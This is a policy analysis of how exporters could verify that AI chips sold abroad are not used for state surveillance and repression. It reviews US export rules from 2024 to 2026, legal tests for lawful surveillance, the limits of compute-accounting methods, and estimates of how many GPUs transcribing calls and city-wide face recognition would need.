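# Verifying that exported AI compute is not used for domestic surveillance and repression

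## What would have to be verified, and who is in a position to look?

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Governments and companies trade it across borders by shipping the chips or by renting buyers time on chips housed elsewhere. Some buyers are states that surveil and repress their own citizens, and an exporter may ask such a buyer to promise not to use the compute for that purpose. Verification means checking whether the buyer keeps the promise.

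Governments in the Middle East and North Africa have repeatedly used cybersecurity products against activists, journalists and academics, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights in *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025). The Centre warns that AI would make these products more capable.

### The computing

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU performs many calculations at the same time, according to the USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide for the US Congress. This suits AI, which consists mostly of simple arithmetic repeated on an enormous scale. Some companies sell AI chips with other designs and names, but "GPU" here refers to all of them.

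An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on many stored numbers, called parameters. Training is the computation that sets them. To train a face-recognition model, for example, engineers run it on a large collection of labelled photographs while a program gradually adjusts the parameters until the model reliably matches pictures of the same person. Inference means running the trained model on new material, such as a frame from a street camera. A workload is any job run on the chips, whether training or inference. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

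Many users of GPUs do not own them. The chips sit by the thousand in data centres. The company or agency that runs a data centre or its cloud service is the operator, and a customer that rents computing from the operator is a tenant. Tenants can have their own customers. For example, a software firm might rent GPUs, build a service that transcribes telephone calls, and sell it to a police force whose name the operator never learns.

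### Unlawful surveillance and ordinary policing

State surveillance is a government's collection or analysis of data about people to identify, follow or assess them. This definition is broader than the one in European export law. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) limit "cyber-surveillance items" to products specially designed for watching people covertly through information and telecommunication systems, which excludes ordinary street cameras. A definition based on design would also miss GPUs, because they are not specially designed for surveillance.

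Repression is what the state then does to people. The European Union's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008), which governs arms exports, lists torture, summary executions, disappearances, arbitrary detention and other major human rights violations as forms of repression. Surveillance identifies and locates the people targeted, but computing can also serve repression without it. For example, the Gulf Centre for Human Rights points out that language models can produce smear campaigns.

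Police forces everywhere watch people, and much of that is lawful. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in its Article 17, protects privacy against interference that is "arbitrary or unlawful". The article does not spell out which limits on privacy it permits, as the UN human rights office observed in OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), so lawyers take guidance from the practice of UN bodies, from case law and from a set of expert principles. A later report under the same title, OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2022), applies the resulting tests to the surveillance of public places:

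- **Legality.** A clear and public law must authorise the measure and limit it.
- **Necessity.** The measure must serve a legitimate aim, such as averting a specific threat to safety, and no less intrusive method should be available.
- **Proportionality.** The aim must be weighty enough to justify the harm to people's rights, including the rights of bystanders.

Judging whether surveillance is necessary and proportionate requires a specific case. A United Nations special rapporteur explained in 2014 that when police target a suspect, a reviewer can weigh the intrusion against its expected value to that investigation. Bulk collection starts without a suspect, so the reviewer can't make that comparison.

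Face recognition can be used for legitimate policing or for repression. After a man held a solo demonstration in the Moscow underground, the Russian authorities used it to identify, locate and arrest him. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2023) records that the protest had endangered neither public order nor safety, and that Russia had violated the man's rights to private life and free expression. The judgment itself, *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), requires detailed rules and strong safeguards for such technology, and found no "pressing social need" for its use here. The court did not condemn face recognition as such, as Cocito (2024) notes in *Glukhin v. Russia*. European data protection guidelines also distinguish between uses. According to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*, they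 accept identifying abducted children but reject searching for rioters in a database of images scraped from the internet.

In both the Moscow case and the search for a child, a typical system uses chips to turn a face into a list of numbers and compare it with stored lists. The arithmetic can be identical. The cases differ in whose face it is, who ordered the search, under what law, and what happened to the person afterwards.

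The law makes the verifier's task slightly easier in two ways. First, legality can be checked partly from public records, and where a state has no law on biometric surveillance, proof that the surveillance takes place is enough to show a breach. OHCHR found that most authorities with biometric systems were running them without a legal basis. Second, OHCHR regards general monitoring of people in public places as "almost invariably disproportionate", so evidence of scale is of some use even when the verifier doesn't know the motives.

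A surveillance system built for a legitimate purpose can later be used for another, and OHCHR warns that this may happen when the political landscape changes. A declaration that is true on the day of sale may be false two years later, and a border check would not catch the change.

### Who holds the machines

What anyone can find out depends first on who runs the data centre. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares four American deals in the Gulf, which cover nearly the full range of operating arrangements.

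**A foreign company runs the cloud.** In Microsoft's partnership with G42, an AI company that the United Arab Emirates effectively controls, G42 owns and operates the data centre and Microsoft runs its Azure cloud inside it. Microsoft therefore holds the customer accounts, billing records and telemetry (the measurements that machines report about their own activity). A binding agreement between the companies provides for a joint compliance committee and arbitration in London, but it appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates, not G42's other projects. Under Amazon's plan with HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned AI company, Amazon is to run the cloud while HUMAIN builds and runs language models on it. Amazon would know HUMAIN as a customer, but not necessarily HUMAIN's own customers.

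**A local company runs imported chips.** Chavez describes a preliminary agreement under which up to 500,000 GPUs a year might go to the Emirates, about 100,000 of them to systems that G42 operates. The exporter sells the hardware but does not run it, so the local company keeps the records under local law. That company may answer to the government whose conduct is in question. Outsiders can see only what the export licence allows, and Chavez expected the licences to require logging, auditability and a right of inspection.

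**A state agency owns the machines.** The closest of Chavez's cases is NVIDIA's sale to HUMAIN, which begins with 18,000 GPUs. HUMAIN belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, has the crown prince as its chairman, and is to own and operate the whole system. As of October 2025, no export licence or oversight agreement for the deal was public. HUMAIN is still a company with commercial ambitions, however. A clearer example would be an interior ministry that owned and ran its own GPUs, because the operator, the tenant and the party suspected of misuse would be the same.

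Chavez concludes that the farther the United States is from the daily operation of these systems, the harder it is to identify a risk. OHCHR notes that digital surveillance is also hard for its targets to observe, and an arrest may be the first sign they get.

### Four claims

"The chips are not being used for repression" sounds like one claim. A verifier would have to break it into four:

1. **Location:** the chips are where the buyer said they would be.
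2. **User:** the people and organisations using them are the ones the buyer named.
3. **Computation:** the chips are doing the kind and amount of work the buyer declared, for example inference on a small model rather than training of a large one.
4. **Purpose:** the work serves the end the buyer declared, and that end is lawful.

This division extends the one in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which sorts methods into checks on location, users and end use. "End use" there covers both the computation performed and its purpose, which require different evidence. One of the paper's end-use methods is an audit of how many FLOP a cloud provider has supplied to each customer, which measures computation but not purpose. The other compares a customer's declared use with its known line of business. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method low in effectiveness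 because a front company can have a plausible line of business. It is also weak at detecting repression, because a police force's declaration of "public safety analytics" matches its line of business whoever the police are looking for.

Verifying the first three claims, about location, user and computation, does not establish the fourth, that the chips are not used for repression. The chips may be in the declared building, serving the declared ministry and running the declared face-matching software, while the ministry uses that software to identify demonstrators. A breach of the first three claims does not prove repression either, since smuggled chips may be training a shopping assistant. Verifiers still need to establish location, user and computation, because otherwise they have no identified workload whose purpose they can investigate. The table shows who holds the evidence in each arrangement.

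| Claim | Foreign cloud company runs the site | Local company runs imported chips | State agency owns the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The operator knows directly | Exporter needs records, visits or signals from the chips | The same, if the agency admits inspectors |
| User | The operator knows its tenants, perhaps not their customers | The local company's records | The agency's own word |
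| Computation | The operator's telemetry | The local company's telemetry, or agreed instruments | Instruments or chip features agreed before the sale |
| Purpose | The tenant knows; the operator may infer | The tenant knows; the exporter may infer | The agency knows |

Another difficulty is that showing what a set of chips did not do requires accounting for everything it did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how this could work for a ban on very large training runs. The operator produces a verifiable receipt for each workload, shows that none of the workloads contributed to a forbidden run, and shows that together they account for the data centre's total capacity, so nothing else could have run. This method suits a ban defined by a number of FLOP. For a ban on repression, every receipt would also need reliable evidence of the workload's purpose, and a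 single small unlabelled job could be the violation.

### Two errors, and how much evidence is enough

A verifier can go wrong by missing an abuse (a false negative) or by accusing a lawful user (a false positive). Reducing one error usually increases the other, and compute accounting shows why. Avellar and Grunewald give the standard sum:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

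Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the workload actually achieves, and an outside verifier may have to guess it. In one day, 1,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second perform a total of about 4.3 × 10²² FLOP at 50 per cent utilisation, or about 3.0 × 10²² at 35 per cent. If the verifier assumes 35 per cent and the operator achieves 50, the operator can hide 1.3 × 10²² FLOP of other work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore considers a deliberately high assumption. But if the verifier assumes 50 per cent, an honest operator whose software runs at 35 per cent will appear to be hiding the same amount.

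*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a monitor could confirm a GPU's declared work by measuring the electric current that feeds it. The monitor depends on a recording of that work. When the recording left out idle periods, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of declared idle time, which at least showed that something was wrong with the system. When the operator slipped forbidden training into the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising an alarm about the declared work.

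The rarer abuse is, the larger the share of accusations that will be false. Suppose a cloud has 1,000 tenants, ten of them abusers, and a test that catches 90 per cent of abusers but wrongly flags 5 per cent of lawful tenants. It will flag nine abusers and about fifty lawful tenants, so about 85 per cent of its accusations will be false. A flag from such a test may still be a good reason to investigate a tenant, but it would be a poor reason to cut off service, since the tenant could be a hospital.

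How much error is tolerable depends on the verifier's goal. To deter a breach, the verifier needs only a credible chance of catching it. If a government gains G from an abuse and loses L if caught, a chance of detection p should deter it once p × L exceeds G, so even a one-in-five chance is enough if the loss is more than five times the gain. Avellar and Grunewald use similar reasoning to defend methods that a determined adversary could evade, because evasion takes resources. The argument is weaker for repression than for smuggling, because a smuggler weighs profit against a fine, while a government that believes its survival is at stake may put G above any loss an exporter could threaten.

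Detecting a breach takes more evidence. There must be an actual sign of one, strong enough to justify an inquiry. Avellar and Grunewald intend their methods for detection, and want suspicion to lead to an investigation, with enforcement only after the breach is confirmed. Proving that a government used imported chips for repression takes still more evidence. An investigator would have to connect a workload on those chips to a watchlist, the watchlist to an official order, and the order to what happened to a particular person. The machines hold evidence of the first connection at most.

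## Do current export rules oblige anyone to look for repression?

Records of who used a chip, and for what, usually exist only because someone had a duty to keep them, and export law can create that duty. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sales of advanced AI chips need a licence and what conditions a licence carries. Its regulations also cover resale abroad and many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

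As of December 2026, US export rules require chip sellers and data centre operators to check in some detail whether their customers are Chinese. No published rule requires them to monitor whether a customer uses the chips for repression. BIS included such a duty in a rule in January 2025, but never enforced the duty and rescinded the rule in November 2026.

### The clause that barred repression

In 2024 BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a new status for data centre operators, the "validated end user". Operators that BIS approves in advance can receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The rule included Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the regulations, which listed what BIS would expect of a validated end user.

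Paragraph 9 of the supplement made the operator responsible for keeping controlled items out of certain activities. Two of its provisions concern repression. One bars support for military and intelligence bodies that BIS has told the operator could enable human rights abuses, so the operator needs only to compare its customers with the names it has received. The other bars any activity that enables human rights abuses or "repression of democracy", including censorship, "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance" and abusive genetic collection. The operator has to judge for itself whether an activity falls under this second provision.

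The words "arbitrary or unlawful" echo Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so an operator whose tenants included a police force would have had to apply the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality itself. The supplement provides no method for applying them and does not specify which documents the operator should request from the police.

Several other paragraphs would have produced evidence:

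- **Paragraph 1** required a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so.
- **Paragraph 10** required a report every February and August on the number and type of advanced chips at each facility, including chips lost, broken, moved or resold.
- **Paragraph 11** required continuous monitoring of customers and of compliance with the supplement's other terms. The operator had to tell BIS of any breach, keep records for five years, and open its records and buildings to BIS.
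- **Paragraph 15** required logs of usage, including use of other companies' software interfaces and of tools for adapting existing models.

Paragraph 11 required operators to monitor compliance with terms that included the "acceptable use policies", the heading under which paragraph 9 appears. Operators would therefore have had to look for repression by their customers and report what they found. The penalties in paragraph 19 ranged from loss of validated status to refusal of future chips.

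The evidence would still not have established the purpose of the computing. Chip inventories help show where the chips are, customer checks help show who uses them, and usage logs help show what they compute. A log might show that an interior ministry had called a face-matching service 40,000 times in a day, but not whose faces it was looking for. The logging requirement is in a paragraph on cybersecurity, so BIS probably wrote it with model theft in mind. The supplement also required accredited outside assessors to certify each operator's cybersecurity every year, but it provided no outside assessor for paragraph 9, so the operator would have reported on its own paying customers unless BIS chose to audit.

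### What became of it

No one ever had to comply with the clause. Most duties under the Diffusion Rule were to start on May 15, 2025, and the baseline security duties of validated end users on January 15, 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' note *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Before either date, on May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

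According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the non-enforcement policy did not formally rescind the regulation and left companies confused about which duties still applied. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy checked against the regulations on August 26, 2026, still contains paragraph 9 in full. For about eighteen months, the published regulations contained a ban on repressive uses that the responsible agency had said it would not enforce.

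BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) cleared up part of the confusion in May 2026. It confirmed that sellers still needed a licence to supply companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country, wherever the companies operated. Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement dates from November 2023, before the Diffusion Rule, and concerns a customer's nationality.

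The Diffusion Rule formally ended on November 19, 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinds the regulations that implemented it and states that the rule "has never been enforced". Supplement No. 10 was one of those regulations. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rescission as covering "most of" the Diffusion Rule, which leaves a little room for doubt. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) lists the framework for data centre validated end users among the parts removed. It is an investor newsletter and so a weak authority on law, but it agrees with BIS's own summary. Paragraph 9 is therefore very probably no longer law, and there is no record of how it would have worked in practice.

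### Licences with unpublished conditions

Without paragraph 9, BIS considers repression mainly when it reviews licence applications. Section 742.7 of the regulations requires officials to weigh the risk that a buyer will use "crime control" items, such as restraints, lie detectors and equipment for analysing fingerprints or voices, to violate human rights. In October 2020 BIS extended this test to other items that need a licence, if the buyer could use them specifically for such violations. The test obliges officials to consider repression before a sale, but nobody has to look for it afterwards unless BIS writes that duty into the licence.

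BIS has not disclosed whether it has done so in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to G42, the Emirati company that hosts Microsoft's cloud, and to HUMAIN, the Saudi state-owned AI company. Both approvals were conditional on security and reporting requirements, which the department did not publish. These requirements may include a clause like paragraph 9, or may deal only with Chinese access to the chips.

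Keeping licence conditions secret makes them harder to enforce, even if they are strict. The people best placed to notice repression are often outside the licensing system, such as a lawyer whose client the police identified by camera, an engineer at a subcontractor, or a local rights group. They cannot report a breach of terms they have never seen. BIS can still enforce the terms, but it has to rely on what the two companies tell it and any inspections the licences allow.

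### The 2026 rule on chips for China

In January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell NVIDIA's H200 and similarly powerful chips to China. Until then, officials refused license applications for these sales by default. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they review applications case by case, provided the seller certifies a list of facts. Several of these concern American supply, for example that exports to China will not delay orders from US customers. The rest concern the buyer and its customers.

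The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use or for weapons of mass destruction, and that no barred party will take part in the sale or access the chips remotely. It must get a description of how the buyer vets customers and pass it to BIS. It must also list any intended remote users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is based there. A buyer that rents out computing must not transfer the parameters of a model trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. It also must not give a barred party remote access to such a model.

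These certifications do not mention human rights or repression, but some of their bars exclude likely abusers. They bar military end users, a term the regulations have long defined broadly enough to include national police and government intelligence organisations. They also bar parties on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations to which exports require a special licence. In October 2019 BIS added Xinjiang's public security bureau and companies such as Hikvision and SenseTime to the list for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. A seller who checks the list is therefore applying a human rights judgment that BIS made years earlier.

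That judgment covers only the organisations BIS has named. Another company could rent H200s to analyse street video for a city government. The seller could still certify everything truthfully, because the company is not listed and policing a city is not a military use. BIS would receive the company's name on the list of remote users, but no description of its work.

Listed companies can also get around the list through their affiliates. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending its controls to affiliates of certain listed organisations, but suspended it that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then, an unlisted affiliate of a listed surveillance company does not automatically fall under the same controls.

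BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the accuracy of relevant certifications, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The rule specifies only one independent check, in which an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale tests the performance of a sample of chips from each shipment before it leaves the United States. Information about who will use the chips comes from the buyer, and the rule specifies no independent check of it.

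### The United Arab Emirates: chips without a licence

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a Federal Register rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, divides buyers in the Emirates into several classes and removes the licence requirement for exports to some of them.

Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, may receive advanced chips without a licence. The rule makes no exception for police or state security, so an interior ministry appears to qualify too.

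That approval does not cover state-owned corporations, contractors or recipients of government grants, but they can ask BIS to approve them individually. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The stated criteria are American national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record and its ability to comply with the rules. Officials could consider human rights under "foreign policy", but the rule does not require them to.

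G42 and its subsidiary Core42 may also receive chips without a licence, but only until April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives further notice. BIS says both will have to apply for approval if they have not become American companies by then. It has published no condition on what their tenants do with the chips.

**Eight American companies**, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have the same access to chips for themselves and their subsidiaries.

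Excluding state-owned corporations and contractors may not stop them from using exported chips. A shipment can go without a licence only if the final recipient and all end users have approval, but BIS has traditionally not treated renting out computing as an export of chips. If that view holds here, a state-owned corporation barred from buying the chips could still rent time on them from an approved operator.

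If a buyer needs no licence under the rule, officials receive no application to review against the human rights test, and they issue no licence that could include a duty to keep logs or admit inspectors. BIS expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, which it counts as a saving of 25 hours and $950. Exporters must still keep records of what they ship, but these records don't cover what happens after delivery.

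BIS has an export control officer in the Emirates who works with the local authorities to stop smuggling networks from diverting American goods. The arrangement is sensible for catching smugglers, which both governments want, but it is poorly suited to detecting repression because the officer's partners belong to the government under suspicion.

BIS notes that approval does not override Part 744 of the regulations, which restricts sales according to the user or the use. Part 744 includes the Entity List and the controls on weapons of mass destruction. It would stop a sale to an Emirati agency that BIS had listed for human rights abuses. But BIS would have to list the agency first, and it would not get the evidence for that listing through the July rule.

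The rule also seems to ease exports of police equipment. In addition to its chip provisions, it lets government agencies and approved companies use Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception for close partners. G42 and Core42 have approval for chips only. The Federal Register text lists crime control among the reasons for control that the exception can now overcome. Read on its own, that text would let an Emirati police force buy American fingerprint analysers without a licence.

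The exception is still subject to the general restrictions in section 740.2. One of these has for years limited licence exceptions for crime-control items largely to NATO members and a few other allies. The July rule adds a paragraph on the Emirates to section 740.2 but does not add the country to that group of allies. Unless BIS has changed the older restriction elsewhere, most crime-control equipment for the Emirates still needs a licence, and the exception covers much less of it than the wording suggests. Oddly, a police force would then need a licence for the machine that reads fingerprints but not for the GPUs that search millions of faces.

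Equipment controlled for other reasons is easier to obtain. BIS mentions thermal imaging cameras, which the approved American companies may now receive to protect their data centres. Government agencies may also use the exception in full.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in a third country. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The November 2026 rule narrows that position. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole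 China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman as welcoming a message to the Chinese Communist Party.

The new control applies when a seller knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to a company based in Macau or a D:5 country, or owned by a parent based there. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. The unit is roughly a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The H200 scores about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to cross the line:

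12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings, because "linked" data centres that share work count as one. If, after delivery, a data centre begins supplying that much computing to such companies, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get a licence. Operators that were already supplying that much when the rule appeared have 90 days to get one, or face restrictions on future exports.

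BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to comply by carrying out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from Macau or a D:5 country. In practice, an operator has to learn who owns or controls each large tenant and keep a running total of the computing each one receives. This is more than the July rule requires of anyone in the Emirates.

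A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, provided the exporter files reports. According to Gayed, these reports are due monthly, starting December 1, 2026. The duty falls on the exporter, which can seldom see how the chips are used.

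BIS's examples of the uses of computing that concern it are weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-attacks, theft of algorithms, and "weaponized disinformation". They do not include a state's surveillance of its own citizens.

### Could the China checks be turned to human rights?

The table compares the duties under each instrument.

| Instrument | Who must record or report | What | Is repression covered? |
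|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement No. 10, January 2025 (never enforced; rescinded) | Approved data centre operator | Chip inventories, customer checks, usage logs, its own breaches | Yes, in paragraph 9 |
| G42 and HUMAIN authorisations, November 2025 | The two companies | Not published | Unknown |
| H200-class chips for China, January 2026 | Seller, using the buyer's information | Customer vetting, certain remote users, physical security | Only where a barred party is also an abuser |
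| UAE rule, July 2026 | Exporter | Shipments | No |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Sellers and data centres | Ownership of customers, volume of computing, some exports to American companies | No |

Supporters of human rights checks could find the November rule encouraging. It already pushes operators to build the expensive part of any customer check, which is a system that collects identities, traces owners, measures each tenant's use and updates the file when something changes. Adding questions about surveillance to an existing file should be much cheaper than starting from nothing.

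The argument is right about user and computation, two of the four claims a verifier has to establish. It is weaker than it looks on repression, because nationality decides which customers receive scrutiny. An operator in a country outside the D:5 group might have two large tenants, each using 1,000 H200s. One is a games studio with a Chinese parent, and the other is the country's interior ministry, which searches street video for the faces of demonstrators. The operator must trace the studio's ownership, add up its computing and confirm that the licence is in place. Once the operator has confirmed that the ministry is an agency of the local government, the new control requires nothing more of the operator. Diversion checks are designed to catch foreigners posing as local customers, and a repressive state agency is usually a local customer using its own name.

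The threshold causes a similar problem. It suits the training of advanced models, which takes large numbers of chips. A ministry that ran its face searches on 100 H200s would still fall far below it if BIS removed the nationality test.

One exemption in the November rule does help the case for reuse. It covers "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what an online shop or social network shows each user. A Chinese retailer may therefore rent more than 760 H200s for this purpose without triggering the licence requirement. Someone has to check that the retailer is using them that way, so BIS already accepts that companies can separate one purpose from another. But the retailer has good reason to open its records, because it benefits from the exemption. A ministry trying to track down demonstrators would gain nothing by describing its work accurately, and it could call the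 work "public safety".

Converting the diversion checks into checks for repression would take at least three changes. BIS would have to make security agencies a reason for scrutiny in any country, lower or drop the volume threshold for them, and ask what the work is for. Paragraph 9 and the monitoring duty in paragraph 11 came close to this combination because they applied to every customer of an approved operator, regardless of the customer's nationality or size. Under current policy in the Emirates, by contrast, being a government agency exempts a buyer from the licence requirement.

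## How much computing does state surveillance need?

A state could transcribe a million hours of telephone calls a day, or read all its citizens' text messages, with fewer than about 760 H200s, the threshold at which the November 2026 rule on remote access begins to apply. It could match faces at station gates without GPUs. The main exception is analysing footage from every street camera in a large city, which could need thousands of GPUs.

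### What each task involves

Face-matching software finds a face in a camera frame, then turns it into a list of numbers (a template) to compare with other templates. Finding faces in live video takes a lot of computing because the software repeats the step frame after frame. Comparing templates takes so little computing that VisionLabs, a face-recognition company, runs it only on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every computer.

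A speech-recognition model transcribes telephone calls. A second model can translate the text, or a single model can do both, as Canary does in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025). Officers can then search the transcripts for a name or pass them to a language model.

A language model reads a message as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An officer might instruct it to answer "yes" if a message mentions a protest. The model reads tokens faster than it writes them, because it can process a whole message at once but has to produce its answer one token at a time.

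Record linking means matching entries in different databases that belong to the same person, using names, birth dates, telephone numbers and number plates. Database software on ordinary servers does most of this. A language model is useful for processing free text, such as police notes, and for writing a summary of each person.

All four tasks are inference, and a state can usually skip training by downloading a finished model. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng et al., 2025) had compared 86 speech-recognition systems by March 2026, of which 74 were open-source. A police force might still adapt a model to a local dialect, but that takes far less computing than training one from scratch.

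### A million hours of calls

The same formula works for every task:

GPUs needed = daily volume of work ÷ daily throughput per GPU

Suppose a state records one million hours of calls a day, and one GPU transcribes 200 hours of speech in an hour. The GPU transcribes 200 × 24 = 4,800 hours a day, so the state needs 1,000,000 ÷ 4,800, or about 208 GPUs.

For comparison, the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* limits G42 and HUMAIN to the equivalent of 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips each. The 208 GPUs would be 0.6 per cent of either company's limit.

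The figure of 200 was an assumption. Srivastav and colleagues measured speeds on an NVIDIA A100, and the table applies their results to the same million hours.

| Model | Languages | Hours transcribed per GPU-hour | GPUs needed | Share of 35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Parakeet v3 | 25 | 1,000 | 42 | 0.1% |
| Cohere Transcribe | 14 | 418 | 100 | 0.3% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 99 | 68.6 | 607 | 1.7% |
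| Meta Omnilingual 7B v2 | 1,676 | 21.2 | 1,965 | 5.6% |

The speeds for the first three models come from long English recordings, and the speed for Meta's model comes from short clips in five other European languages. Cohere's model made the fewest errors of the four on long recordings, so 100 GPUs is a reasonable central estimate. A state that wants to listen to a minority whose language the faster models don't cover may have to use Meta's model and about twenty times as many GPUs.

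The percentages are probably too high, because the A100 is two generations older than the GB300. However, the formula assumes that every GPU is busy all day. That is realistic for recorded calls, which can be transcribed overnight, but police who want live transcripts need enough GPUs for the busiest hour.

Translation need not add much computing. Canary transcribes short English clips at 749 times the speed of speech. If it translated at the same speed, about 56 GPUs could translate a million hours of speech in a day.

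### A city's cameras

The Moscow metro photographs passengers as they walk through the gates and compares their faces with a database. According to Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, police have used the system to stop government critics, some on their way to protests. Moscow's transport department says the video system behind it, Sfera, uses VisionLabs technology.

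Such gates require little computing, according to the timings in VisionLabs' *Appendix A. Specifications*. On eight threads of a server CPU (a thread is one of the streams of work that a processor handles at once), finding a face takes about 0.02 seconds and making a template with one of the slower models takes about 0.1 seconds. If the gates photograph seven million passengers a day, the total is 840,000 seconds of work. Two of the 40-thread servers that VisionLabs used for its tests can do that in a day, because together they provide ten groups of eight threads. Handling rush hour might take ten servers.

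Comparing the templates adds almost nothing to the computing needed. An older edition of the VisionLabs figures gives about 27 million comparisons a second on a single thread when the list is long. At that rate, one thread could check seven million passengers against a watchlist of 100,000 people in about seven hours. Checking them against all 13 million or so residents of Moscow would take about 40 threads running all day. Identifying everybody rather than only looking for suspects therefore requires one extra server, although the legal difference is very important.

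Street cameras need much more computing because they never stop filming. NVIDIA's *RT-CV Performance* reports how many high-definition video streams one GPU can handle while finding and tracking objects in all 30 frames of every second. The best result for a server GPU is 50 streams. Moscow has 217,000 cameras equipped to recognise faces and number plates, according to *How Russia Is Using Face Recognition to Punish Dissidents*. Together they film 5.2 million hours a day, and one GPU can process 50 × 24 = 1,200 of them:

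5,208,000 ÷ 1,200 = 4,340 GPUs, or 12 per cent of 35,000

Two heavier detection models in the same test processed only 11 and 6 streams per GPU. At 6 streams per GPU, the city would need about 36,000 GPUs, more than the whole authorisation. Newer chips may not reduce the number much. NVIDIA also publishes results for the B200, which is from the same generation as the GB300. If those results are in frames per second, as seems likely, a B200 running a similar detection model handles about 42 streams.

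These figures assume that the state analyses every frame from every camera, which it rarely has reason to do. People stay in view for several seconds, so five frames a second may be enough, which would reduce 4,340 GPUs to about 720. The state may also leave most cameras out of the analysis. Reuters reports that when Moscow launched its network in 2017, only a little over 3,000 of its 160,000 cameras were connected to face recognition. Sixty GPUs could analyse video from 3,000 cameras. Biometric Update's *Russia spends $1B on video surveillance purchases* says that no more than 5 per cent of the cameras the Russian state bought in 2024 had face recognition. The estimates also fit a police-linked computing centre in Urumqi, China. *How China's Intrusive Surveillance Runs On US AI Technology* (Mozur and Clark, 2020) describes the centre as connecting to 10,000 video feeds but analysing 1,000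 at once, which would take about 20 of today's GPUs.

Some surveillance computing is done on site, without a data centre. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026) examines a 2024 contract for a vocational school in Xinjiang run by a paramilitary organisation under American sanctions. The school ordered 15 face-recognition terminals for its canteen and doors. Each stores 50,000 faces, identifies a person in under 0.2 seconds, and sends an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew. Ten desktop computers with NVIDIA gaming cards do further face recognition. The whole system cost about $113,000, and its graphics cards are below the performance threshold for American export controls.

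Newer video analysis uses vision-language models, which need more computing. These models take images as well as text, so an officer can ask whether anyone in a scene is holding a banner. NVIDIA's *RTVI-VLM Performance* tests a small one on live video, at eight frames a second and low resolution. One server GPU could answer a yes-or-no question about 51 streams, or write short descriptions of 33. At those rates, Moscow's cameras would need about 4,260 GPUs (12 per cent of 35,000) to answer the question, or 6,580 (19 per cent) to write the descriptions.

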